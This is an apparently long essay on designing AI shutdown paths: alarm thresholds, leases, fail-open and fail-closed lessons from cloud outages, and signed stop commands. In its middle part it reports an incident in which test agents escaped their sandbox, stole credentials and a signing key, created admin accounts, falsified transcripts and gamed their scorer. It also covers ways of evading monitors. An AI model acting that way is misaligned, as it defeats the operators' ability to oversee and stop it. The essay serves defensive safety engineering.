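A wide shutdown needs stronger evidence, and requiring two kinds of alarm appears to provide it. If each kind gives a false alarm in one session in 100,000 and the two are independent, both will give a false alarm in one session in 10 billion. Shutting down the service whenever both go off in the same session would then cause a false shutdown about once every three years.

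In practice, the alarms will share causes, as reactor channels do. A customer's authorized security test might set off a reasoning monitor, a network alarm and a decoy credential within minutes. If just 1 percent of one monitor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off another monitor, both will go off in one session in 10 million, or once a day. A wide stop should therefore require signals from unrelated accounts as well as from different kinds of detector, so that one customer's test cannot shut down the service for everyone.

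Operators can also watch for a sudden increase in alarms. One hundred false alarms a day is about four an hour. If they occurred independently and at a steady rate, 15 or more in an hour would happen by chance only about once in three and a half years. But a faulty update to the monitor could produce thousands of false alarms at once, so an increase from only one monitor justifies paging people but not stopping the model.

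One way to apply these principles is:

| Evidence | Automatic response | Decision for staff |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm from a reasoning monitor | Hold the session before its next action | Release the session or end it |
| Use of a decoy credential | End the session and disable its credentials | Whether to suspend the account |
| Different kinds of alarm from one account | Suspend that account's agents | Whether to restore them |
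| A surge of one kind of alarm across many accounts | Hold the flagged sessions and page staff | Whether to stop the model |
| Several independent kinds of alarm across unrelated accounts, with no answer to the page | Stop the model | When to restart it |

Reports from employees, customers and victims would go to the same staff, who could order a stop at any level. No single report should shut down the model automatically, because anyone could then cause an outage by making up a report.

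### Whether people are too slow

A common objection to leaving wide stops to people is that AI agents act too fast. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents averaged about 150 actions every half hour. Under OpenAI's rules, staff might receive an alert 30 minutes after the monitor flags the activity and spend another 30 minutes checking it. At that pace, agents could take about 300 actions in the hour, and one may be enough to steal a password.

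The events of July 19 seem to support the objection. OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a server.

However, they began reading the secrets at 14:43. A pause 30 minutes after the alarm would have come more than two hours earlier. People could have acted in time, although the alarm was about unusual account activity and only later became clearly connected to the tests. A rule that requires a pause when staff are unsure is meant for this situation.

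Automatic systems can also be slow if they fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident on September 20, when an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The emergency countdown should therefore continue after someone acknowledges an alert, until staff have either cleared the alert or confirmed that the run has stopped.

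Automatic narrow stops answer much of the objection, because they can pause a suspicious session within seconds while people decide whether to do more. But they don't help with sessions that no monitor has flagged, where the speed of the human decision still matters. In July, about three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first access to Hugging Face's internal data. People could have decided on a wide stop in that time if they had understood the evidence. If future agents can do the same in minutes, operators may have to let a combination of independent alarms stop a whole model without waiting for a person, as a reactor's trips do, and accept more false shutdowns.

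## What a service should do when the shutdown signal is lost

A command to stop a model usually travels over a network to the gateways and servers that run it, and the network may fail during the same incident that made the stop necessary. If the network fails, a server's response depends on whether it runs until it receives a stop command or only while it has permission.

### A command to stop or a permission to run

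A server that relies on a stop command runs the model until the command arrives. If the line is down, the command is lost and the model keeps running. A server can instead require permission to run, in the form of a fresh message at regular intervals. Engineers then stop the model by withholding the message, and a cut line also stops it.

A repeated message that permits a service to run is the software form of de-energize to trip. It does the job of the current in a trip breaker's coil, so anything that interrupts the message stops the service. This includes faults in the permission system itself, which cause outages for users.

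Suppose the line to a server is down 0.1 percent of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If the server runs until it receives a stop command, those hours cause no outage, but a command sent at a random moment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost. If the server runs only while it receives a permission signal, with no grace period, a failed line can't block the stop, but the model is off for 8.8 hours a year. The 1 in 1,000 figure assumes that faults and emergencies are unrelated, which is wrong if an intruder cuts the line on purpose. If the server needs a permission signal, that attack only causes an outage, although some attackers may want that.

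A stop command is safer if the server has to confirm that it received it. If no confirmation arrives within a few seconds, staff know they have to try another method, such as cutting the building's power, though the model keeps running in the meantime.

The oldest form of permission to run is the dead man's switch, such as a pedal that a train driver has to keep pressing. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, an online essay, proposes a version for AI in which a mechanical timer on the power circuit of a group of AI chips cuts the power unless a person resets it. In one of the essay's examples, staff have a week to do so. Unlike an automatic message, such a timer can detect that the people in charge have lost access or can't act. But it can also cause a false stop if staff forget to reset it. If they had to reset it daily and forgot once in 1,000 days, they would shut down the service about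 once every three years.

Commenters on the essay objected that a timer protects only the machines that have one, so a model copied elsewhere would escape it. One also pointed out that a handler who controls the reset could use it to blackmail the AI. The handler could also blackmail the company or its customers.

### Why cloud services are built to keep running

Cloud companies usually design their systems to keep their last state when they lose contact with the control plane. Amazon calls this static stability. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* explains that the system may miss updates while something it depends on is down, but whatever was already working continues to work. AWS's *Static stability* gives the example of a rented server, which can keep running and start again after a reboot without the control plane. AWS prefers this design because control planes have more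 moving parts than the machines they manage and so fail more often.

This reasoning is sound for ordinary faults, but a shutdown order is exactly the kind of update that a statically stable server misses.

*Orion* (Ferguson, Gribble and colleagues, 2021) describes the software that controls the switches in Google's data centers. When the controller loses contact with switches, its response depends on how much capacity the network would lose by avoiding them. When only a few are out of contact, the controller treats them as failed and sends traffic around them, which does little harm because other switches have room. When it loses contact with many at once, avoiding them all would cripple the network, so it leaves the traffic where it is. Google's engineers found that holding the last state was "almost always appropriate", because the fault usually lay in the controller or its connections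 and the switches were working normally.

A gap in this arrangement caused a major outage in 2019. According to Ferguson and colleagues, a maintenance event disabled a whole group of controllers, and one part of the network withdrew its routes instead of holding them. Users lost service even though most of the equipment could still carry their traffic.

Holding the last state works only while that state remains suitable. On July 18, 2025, part of Google's network lost its controller but ran without trouble until the network's layout changed. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces Google's explanation that traffic kept following the old routes, which overloaded some links and lost data. In an AI service, the emergency itself makes the old instruction unsuitable.

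A time limit reduces this problem. According to a Google report on the 2019 outage, quoted in *Impact of Controller Failures in Software-Defined Networks* (2019), the network should run without its controllers only "for a period of time".

### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Google's Service Control program checks requests to its cloud services against each customer's permissions and quotas. On June 12, 2025, it crashed in every region. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the crash to new quota-checking code released two weeks earlier. Google had installed the code region by region to catch mistakes, but the gradual release didn't expose the fault because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared.

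At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read them again and crashed again.

Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The new code had a "red button" to turn it off, which was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. Smaller regions recovered first, but us-central1, one of the largest, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database and overloaded it. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) puts the whole incident at 7 hours and 27 minutes, because some products took longer to recover. Machines that customers were already renting were largely unaffected, and BTW Media cites Google's statement that the main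 failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure or streaming resources.

Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that Service Control could still serve requests when a check failed. It also promised to spread policy data gradually and to make restarting programs wait random intervals.

Failing open would have kept most requests flowing that day. If the program had skipped only the quota checks, some customers might have used more than their share for a few hours. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, points out that Service Control also handles authorization. Skipping every check would therefore have been far riskier, because strangers might have reached private data. Dividing the program would let Google fail open on quotas and closed on authorization.

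An AI company could store its shutdown orders in a system like this, as one more policy to check on each request. A crash in that system could then bring back a model that engineers had already stopped if the system failed open, or would stop every model behind it if the system failed closed.

### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its modules scores how likely each visitor is to be a bot, or automated program. The module relies on a file of traits to look for, which Cloudflare replaces every few minutes.

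Cloudflare (2025) explains that on November 18, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The module had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the code crashed because it had no other way to handle that. Visitors to many websites saw error pages.

The errors began at about 11:20 UTC. At first the database produced good and bad files in turn, so the network kept recovering and failing, and engineers suspected an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and sent out an older one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything was back to normal by 17:06.

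Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its software at the time. The new version returned errors. The old one kept working but gave every visitor a score of zero, as if all of them were bots. Customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing, but for those who blocked bots the old version failed closed, because the zero score made their rules refuse everyone, including real people.

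Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concluded that the network should have let traffic through with a reasonable substitute score, and that customers would then probably have noticed nothing. The risk would have been about three hours of weaker protection against programs that copy websites or try stolen passwords. Most sites would accept that to stay online, but a bank under attack might not. Cloudflare (2025) said in December that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

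By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished its repairs. Its software now rejects a file it can't read and keeps the previous one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no usable earlier file, the software fails open when reduced service would be better than none, and fails closed otherwise.

#### Fast orders can also cause outages

Cloudflare traced both the November outage and another on December 5 to configuration changes that reached its whole network within seconds. It now releases such changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. A gradual release is too slow for a shutdown order, which needs the same kind of fast worldwide channel that spread those changes.

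Cloudflare's December outage started when engineers, following their standard procedure, used a kill switch to turn off a rule in an internal testing tool. They had used the switch successfully before, but never on a rule that ran a second set of rules. The software skipped the second set as intended, then crashed when it tried to read the results. The outage affected about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handled and lasted about 25 minutes.

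Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's commentary, still strongly favors kill switches, because every system eventually behaves in ways its builders didn't expect, and its operators then need to be able to change it while it runs. An AI company can make the fast channel safer by limiting the messages it can carry. If the only valid messages are "run", "restrict" and "stop", engineers can test all three on every kind of server beforehand, and software can easily reject a blank or oversized message.

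Rejecting bad messages matters because a broken check can return wrong data instead of none. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes such a case at the company's customer support site, which was designed to bypass an account-checking system that didn't respond. During an outage that October, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass never started and the site locked out legitimate customers. A server should treat an unreadable permission as a missing one and continue under the last valid permission until it expires.

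### A lease that lasts 15 minutes

A lease holds the last state for a limited time and then fails closed. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, introduced the method for computers that keep temporary copies of shared files. For an AI model, the arrangement could work like this:

1. A program called the issuer sends each server a digitally signed lease for a named model. The lease lasts for a time *T*, here 15 minutes.
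2. The server requests a new 15-minute lease at an interval *r*, here every minute.
3. To stop the model, staff set the issuer to answer these requests with a stop order. Every server still in contact stops within about a minute.
4. A server that gets no answer keeps trying. If its last lease runs out first, it stops.

When the line fails, the newest lease is between zero and one minute old, so the server has 14 to 15 minutes left:

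time until a cut-off server stops ≤ *T*

longest interruption it can always ride out ≈ *T* − *r*

Users would not notice an interruption shorter than about 14 minutes. After 15 minutes, plus a small allowance for clock error, staff who have lost contact with a site can also expect every correctly working server there to have stopped, even though none has confirmed it. A stop command can't give them that assurance when contact is lost.

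Fourteen minutes would cover a brief network fault but none of the large outages of 2025. If the issuer had depended on Service Control, the model would have stopped when Service Control failed in June. A four-hour lease would have lasted through the main failures at Google and Cloudflare, but it would let a cut-off agent run for four hours. At the pace of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, about five actions a minute, the agent could take 1,200 actions instead of 75.

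The traffic from renewals hardly affects the choice. Ten thousand servers renewing once a minute send about 167 short messages a second. Gray and Cheriton also found that short leases were efficient. In their file system, a 10-second lease removed about 90 percent of the checking traffic that a zero-length lease would have caused.

#### Three issuers

If a single issuer is unreachable 0.1 percent of the time, false stops total about 8.8 hours a year, ignoring the ride-through. Suppose instead that there are three independent issuers and a server may run while it holds valid leases from any two. A false stop then requires two issuers to be unreachable at once. By the voting formula used for reactor channels, the probability of this is about 3 × 0.001², or 0.000003, which is about 1.6 minutes a year.

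The number of leases a server needs also determines how many issuers have to cooperate in a real shutdown:

| Valid leases needed to run | Issuers that must refuse to stop the model | False stops per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | All three | Less than a second |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | 1.6 minutes |
| 3 of 3 | Any one | 26 hours |

Under the two-out-of-three rule, one broken issuer can neither stop the model nor keep it running against the other two.

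The three issuers don't have to agree with one another. *PaxosLease* (Trencseni, Gazso and Reinhardt, 2012) describes how several machines can negotiate a lease without synchronized clocks. This negotiation is useful when only one machine at a time may be in charge of a database. But any number of servers may run a model, so each server can count its own valid leases.

Anything the issuers share can undo most of the improvement. If all three rely on the same address directory or signing service that fails 0.01 percent of the time, its failures cause about 53 minutes of false stops a year, more than 30 times as much as the independent faults.

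The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a fault of this kind. AWS ran three copies of a program that updated the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database. The copies ran on independent hardware in separate zones, but they all wrote to the same record. One copy checked that its list of addresses was current, then fell far behind. Another installed a newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer list with its outdated one, which the other copy deleted, leaving the database without an address in Northern Virginia. Restoring the addresses took more than two and a half hours.

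These yearly totals are pessimistic because the model keeps running during a fault until its lease expires. Six nine-minute faults would not stop a model with a 15-minute lease, but one 53-minute fault would stop it for about 39 minutes, plus the time it takes to return to service.

#### Clocks, pauses and stored copies

A lease is only as good as the clock that measures it. Gray and Cheriton subtract two amounts from its length:

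usable term = *T* − time for the lease to arrive − allowance for clock error

If a 900-second lease takes one second to arrive and the server's clock may run 1 percent slow, the server should treat the lease as expiring after 890 seconds on its own clock. *Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?* (emptysqua.re) describes a similar correction for the rate at which clocks drift apart.

Sudden clock jumps are worse than drift. In a critique of the leasing system Redlock, Kleppmann (2016) points out that a computer's time of day can jump forward or back when an administrator or a time server corrects it. If the clock went back an hour during a 15-minute lease, the lease could last 75 minutes. Servers should therefore measure leases with a timer that only counts forward. They should start the timer when they send the request, so that a slow reply shortens the lease.

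Even with a perfect clock, a program that freezes between checking its lease and acting on it can act after the lease has expired. Kleppmann notes that programs sometimes pause for minutes while they clear memory, and that GitHub's network once delayed messages for about 90 seconds. Checking again just before acting doesn't solve the problem, because the program can freeze after the second check too. The slow AWS program had the same problem, because its check was out of date by the time it acted.

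Kleppmann's solution is to have the receiving system check the lease too. Each new lease has a higher number, which the holder attaches to everything it sends. A storage system that has accepted work under lease 34 rejects a late message under lease 33. An AI company could adapt this for agents by raising the number at each shutdown and having databases and payment systems reject commands with an older number. These systems could reject old commands only after receiving the new number, so those that control the most dangerous actions would need their own connection to the issuers.

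Stored copies of a lease can extend it by accident. If a gateway saves the answer "this model may run" for 10 minutes without saving the expiry time, a 15-minute lease can last 25 minutes. Each stored copy has to keep the original expiry time. A server also has to check the lease while it is writing a reply, say every few seconds, because checking only when the request arrives could let a long reply continue for another 43 minutes.

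Restarts are harder to handle because a forward-counting timer begins again from zero after a reboot, so the server can't tell how much of its old lease remains. The safe response is to discard the lease and request another. But the server then can't restart while the issuers are unreachable, which sacrifices part of the static stability that cloud engineers value.

### When every lease expires at once

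Resetting a switch that goes off by mistake is not always as simple as *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* suggests. After a long failure of the issuers, thousands of servers need new leases at once. In the AWS outage, the reset took longer than the original fault.

AWS uses leases to keep track of the physical machines on which customers rent servers. The program that renews them depends on DynamoDB, so the leases began to expire when the database lost its address. Customers' existing servers kept running, because these leases control only changes such as starting a new server. When the database returned at 2:25 a.m., the program tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue. Engineers had no prepared procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, and all the leases were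 back in place at 5:28 a.m. If the leases had been permissions to run, customers' existing servers would have stopped.

Staggering retries helps prevent such a pileup. Ten thousand servers that each retry every five seconds send 2,000 requests a second, 12 times the normal rate. The requests spread out if each server waits a random time and doubles the range of possible waits after every failure. The longest wait has to stay short, perhaps 30 seconds, or some servers would stop needlessly because they hadn't retried since the issuer came back.

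The company can also give servers leases of different lengths, for example between 10 and 15 minutes. In a long failure, servers would then stop over about five minutes instead of nearly all at once, and staff could see the first ones stop while most were still working. But the remaining servers receive the traffic of those that stop. Once half have stopped, the others have twice their normal load, so the gateway has to start refusing some requests early.

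A server's response to an expired lease also affects recovery. During the outage, credentials expired on some machines in Amazon's Redshift data service. Automatic software tried to replace the machines but couldn't, because AWS was unable to start new ones. The last of the affected customers regained service more than a day after the database had recovered. A model server whose lease expires should therefore refuse work but keep the weights in memory, so that it can resume within seconds of receiving a new lease. If it receives an explicit stop order, it should clear the weights from memory.

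### Different defaults for different work

Most lost signals will come from ordinary faults. Let *p* be the chance that a lost signal coincides with a real need to stop, *H* the harm the model would do by continuing and *C* the harm of a needless stop. Stopping is the better default when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If one lost signal in 10,000 coincides with an emergency, stopping is worthwhile only if *H* is at least 9,999 times *C*. A chatbot that helps people write letters would rarely meet that test. An agent with administrator access to a bank's computers might, because it could do enormous damage and an hour's pause would do comparatively little harm. Nobody has good estimates of *p*, and it rises if an attacker can cut the line. The comparison still shows why a single default for all of a model's work would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others.

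Leases can differ by what the model is able to do. The lengths here are illustrative:

| Work | Lease | When the lease expires |
|---|---|---|
| Chat replies without tools | 4 hours | Refuse new requests, or pass them to a fallback model |
| Agent that can only read files | 1 hour | Finish the current step and wait |
| Agent that can send messages, change data or spend money | 15 minutes | Hold the next action until staff or a new lease allow it |
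| Agent with administrator access, or a test of hacking abilities | 2 minutes | Stop at once and disable the agent's credentials |

The shortest lease would cause the most false stops, but they would interrupt relatively few users. The long lease for chat would have lasted through most of the disruption at Google and Cloudflare in 2025.

A company can also give one server two expiry times. After 15 minutes without contact, the server enters a restricted mode in which the model still answers questions but can't use tools, start new agents or work on long tasks. After four hours, it stops. AWS's machine leases had a similar effect in October, when expiry blocked new servers but didn't affect existing ones.

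Google's capacity rule could refine this. If a few servers lose contact, the company can stop them promptly, because others will take over their users. If most servers lose contact together, the issuers have probably failed, and restricted mode would avoid a general outage. Agents still shouldn't keep their full permissions in that case, because an intruder trying to disable the shutdown system would also cut off many servers at once.

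Restricted mode helps only when the danger comes from tools. It would not stop a model from giving instructions for making a weapon, because an ordinary chat reply can contain them. The server also has to enforce the restriction itself, without relying on a central service that may be unreachable.

Stopping an agent while it is changing data can also leave records wrong, as when a bank transfer halts after taking money from one account but before adding it to another. Databases can group such steps into a transaction, which either finishes completely or leaves no change. An agent whose lease runs out should have a limited time, perhaps 30 seconds, to complete or cancel its open transaction, but should not be able to begin another.

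## Whether the shutdown path can be trusted

A reactor's trip breakers can jam by accident, but an AI service's shutdown path may also have to withstand deliberate interference from an intruder, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that has gained access to the servers. OpenAI's July 2026 incident is a rare real test of such a path, because agents took control of some of the systems that staff were trying to shut down.

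### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The agents were supposed to work without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests to measure the models' full abilities. The incident began in these internal tests, and OpenAI says it did not affect the public service or customers' data.

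METR counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass the test. In Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood explain that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Agents with no particular wish to keep running can therefore still attack a shutdown path if controlling the company's systems helps them with something else.

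The main events, in UTC, were:

| Date | Agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the package server | Received an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Had overloaded the server the night before | Opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 6–7 | Failed in early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server | Put the rebuilt server online and resumed the hacking tests |
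| July 8 | Reached the internet again | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face and regained administrator access to the package server | |
| July 19 | Regained that access again and read stored credentials, including some for a security tool | Received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | Blocked ExploitGym from running |
| July 23 | | Reported the research model's whole family shut down |
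| July 25 | | Stopped all training and inference of the research model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | | Found and shut down another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family |

#### What took so long

On July 5, responders quickly rebuilt the server and had it online about five and a half hours after opening the incident, with the known weaknesses blocked. But they left the agents' access to it largely in place. About 47 hours later, agents reached a public website through a previously unknown flaw. Blocking one way out helps little if the agents can find another, and OpenAI was testing these agents on that skill.

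The staff treated the July 5 incident as a compromised server, when the larger problem was the models' behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior doesn't fit neatly into the usual safety or security categories and may need specialists from several teams. It doesn't explain the advice on June 27 to let the test continue. The blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, criticizes OpenAI for reflecting too little on its decisions. That criticism seems fair, because a faster off switch would not have helped on June 27 if nobody chose to use it.

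The delay on July 19 gave agents time to gain administrator control of a Kubernetes cluster and take over parts of the test environment before responders began stopping the tests. Any stop order sent through that cluster would have relied on software that the agents could control as fully as the staff could. Responders also had to remove what the agents had left behind, including 22 administrator accounts. One account, created at 16:48, lasted until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after the first stops.

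Finding every copy of the model took longest. OpenAI blocked the test on July 20 but found the last checkpoint nine days later. That checkpoint had little traffic, so it was easy to miss. Judging by these dates, OpenAI had no complete list of where the model family was running. It is also unclear why training and inference still had to stop on July 25 if the whole family had shut down by July 23, unless the earlier report missed some of the work.

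A model is easier to pause when few people use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a long-running model after the model took unwanted actions during limited internal use. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

Responders also need records that the agents can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. The two statements may concern different records. Either way, staff should confirm a stop with measurements the agents can't tamper with, such as the chips' electricity use.

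OpenAI's public products have more protection against this behavior. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the products' software and standing instructions cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That makes an attack on the public service's shutdown path less likely without making the path itself more secure. An agent that escapes from a research test could still threaten the path if the test and the public service share passwords or machines.

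### A central stop for research models

By November, OpenAI had built a central system to track and stop research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is connected to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how a job is stopped. A monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks for output from a model, the serving software checks the job's permission and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all the jobs that depend on it. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, but the company's public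 models have separate arrangements.

Control Room would probably have shortened the work that followed the first stops on July 19, but not the five and a half hours before staff began to act. A central list also makes a forgotten checkpoint less likely. Failing closed is a sensible choice for research. An opponent who disables Control Room causes an outage but can't keep a model running that way. To keep one running, the opponent would have to forge a permission, change the software that checks permissions, or load the model on a server that doesn't check them.

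### Keeping opponents off the path

The shutdown path needs its own credentials, kept in a separate store. Some of the secrets that agents read on July 19 belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them to silence an alarm, but an intruder who can read credentials for both the research systems and their alarms might be able to disable both. An administrator of the ordinary systems should not be able to open the shutdown path's store, reset its passwords or add an account to it.

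The shutdown path also needs separate hardware. The July agents broke out of an isolated program and could then reach everything else on the machine running it. The issuers that grant permission to run should therefore use machines that never run a model or an agent's code.

The check on each model server is harder to protect, because it has to be close to the model. One option is the server's management controller, a small separate computer on the circuit board that can cut the power without relying on the main processor. It would serve the same purpose as a reactor's trip breakers. Management controllers have had serious security flaws, so staff still need a way to open the building's breakers by hand.

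Dividing responsibility for the shutdown switch limits what one dishonest or mistaken employee can do. The engineers who run the model may use the switch, but other people should maintain it and approve changes to it. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. Separating these jobs costs money and leaves fewer experts for each one, which matters most at a small company.

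No AI agent should be able to change the shutdown path's code, settings or list of authorized users. A company that lets agents write and install its software could break this rule even if nobody hacks in. OpenAI plans to have its own models test its research systems for weaknesses. Such models can usefully attack a copy of the shutdown system on isolated machines, provided that people review the findings and make the changes. Agents should not be able to read the live system's alarm settings, since an agent that knows the threshold can stay just below it.

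An attack in 2017 shows why changes to a shutdown system should require somebody on site. Intruders installed malicious software on the emergency shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. FireEye, the security company that investigated, found that a check between redundant processors failed, and the controllers shut the plant down. The fail-safe design turned the attack into an unnecessary shutdown, but it might not have done so if the intruders' software had worked.

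#### One-way links

The NRC's cybersecurity guidance sorts a nuclear plant's digital equipment into levels, with safety systems in the most protected one. Data can flow from that level to less protected ones, for example to an office display, but not back. Plants can enforce this with a data diode, a cable with a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so even someone with a stolen password can't send data backward through it.

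An AI service can't isolate its shutdown system so completely. A reactor's protection system has its own pressure sensors, but a monitor for AI has to read text that the model wrote, possibly to mislead it. OpenAI found that some models tried to fool their automatic graders this way. The company can limit the damage by making every link carry data in one direction:

- Model servers send their logs to the monitor.
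- The monitor sends the issuers only a job number and an alarm level.
- The issuers send leases and stop orders to the model servers.

A compromised monitor could still suppress a real alarm or raise a false one, but it could not send the issuers a program or a new password. The model servers have no direct link to the issuers.

The one-way link would remove a route for attack, but it conflicts with a lease system in which each server requests its own renewals. The issuers would instead have to broadcast new leases every minute. Each lease would need to state when it was issued, because a server could no longer time it from its own request. This would make the server's clock more important, and the model must not be able to change it.

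#### Signed commands

A server also has to know that an order is genuine. The issuer can digitally sign each message with a private key, and servers can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. The message should name the model and include an expiry time and a number that rises with each order. Otherwise, an intruder could record a permission to run and resend it after the model had stopped.

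Signatures no longer protect a system once someone steals the private key. On July 13, agents took the package server's signing key and forged an administrator pass. Six days later, agents running a different model found a copy of the key that earlier agents had left behind, and it still worked. Revoking individual passes would not have solved the problem, because anyone with the key could make more.

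An issuer can keep its key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the attached computer may still be able to use the device to sign messages, so lifting a stop should require a person to press a button on the device itself. The company can also use different keys for stopping and running, so that someone who stole the stop key could cause an outage but could not use that key to restart a dangerous model.

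The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It also reports that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected, which makes them the safer choice for signing shutdown orders.

### When somebody misuses the switch

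A switch that is easy to use in an emergency is also easy to misuse. A criminal might steal the stop key and demand money not to use it, or threaten an employee who has access. An employee might also select the wrong model by mistake. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that shutting down AI could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organizations to plan for it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who may use them, what they would turn off and when.

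In January 2018, a Hawaii state employee who apparently mistook a drill for a real attack sent a false missile alert to phones across the islands. The state took 38 minutes to correct it, and then began requiring two people to approve an alert.

A reactor operator can scram the reactor without asking anyone, because a needless scram does little harm compared with a late one. Stopping one AI session also does little harm, so one person should be able to do it. Stopping a model for millions of users is a better candidate for two-person approval, provided that the company has more than two people who can approve it.

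Suppose each authorized person has a 95 percent chance of answering a page within five minutes. If one particular person has to answer, the stop is late 5 percent of the time. If two particular people both have to answer, it is late almost 10 percent of the time. If any two of five people are enough, the chance of a late stop falls to about 3 in 100,000, provided the five respond independently. A failure of the paging system would delay them all, so the company needs another way to call them.

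The delay can be short too. If each person takes five minutes on average and response times follow an exponential distribution, the first of five people answers after an average of one minute and the second after two and a quarter, so requiring a second approval adds 75 seconds. At their pace against Hugging Face, the July agents could have taken about six more actions in that time. On July 19, an extra 75 seconds would have added little to the hours spent interpreting the alert.

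If each of five accounts has a 1 percent chance of being misused in a year, a shutdown switch that any one of them can operate has about a 5 percent chance of being misused. Requiring any two accounts to agree lowers this to about 0.1 percent if the misuses are unrelated. But a thief who breaks into the company's login system might get all five accounts at once, and two people who read the same mistaken AI-written summary may make the same mistake. Approvers should therefore use separate devices, preferably work at different sites, and look at some of the original evidence.

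A company could let one person pause a model immediately while a second reviews the decision. It must then decide what happens if nobody completes the review. For ordinary chat, the pause could end after 15 minutes, which would limit the harm one person could do. For agents with administrator access, the pause should continue until two people agree to lift it, since an attacker might be preventing the second person from responding. Each person also needs a duress code, which appears to approve an order but silently warns security staff that the person entering it is being forced to do so.

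### Giving an AI its own off button

The measures above assume that an AI may resist or ignore a shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers instead making its own shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) discussed AI that seeks its own shutdown, and Goldstein and Robinson (2025) developed the idea.

Conitzer proposes two enclosures, one inside the other, with an off button between them. The developers make the inner enclosure weak enough that any AI with worrying abilities can get out, and the outer one as strong as they can. A weak AI can't reach the button, so it does its assigned work. A stronger one gets out of the inner enclosure and presses the button, which shuts it down before it can break through the outer one. The proposal is named after the safety valve on a boiler, which opens when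 the pressure gets too high.

The inner enclosure needs an exit for every dangerous ability. The developers could detect unrestricted internet access, for instance, by setting up a public website and telling the AI that a single visit will open the enclosure or shut the AI down immediately. They could detect an ability to manipulate people by setting puzzles about what other people think. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating someone, or the AI could become dangerous before it solved them.

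Conitzer sets out what a proof of safety would require. Let *c* be a list of scores for an AI's abilities, high enough to be dangerous. There must be a lower set of scores, *a*, that is enough to escape the inner enclosure. Before the developers build an AI with abilities *c*, they must test one with abilities *b*, where:

*a* < *b* < *c*

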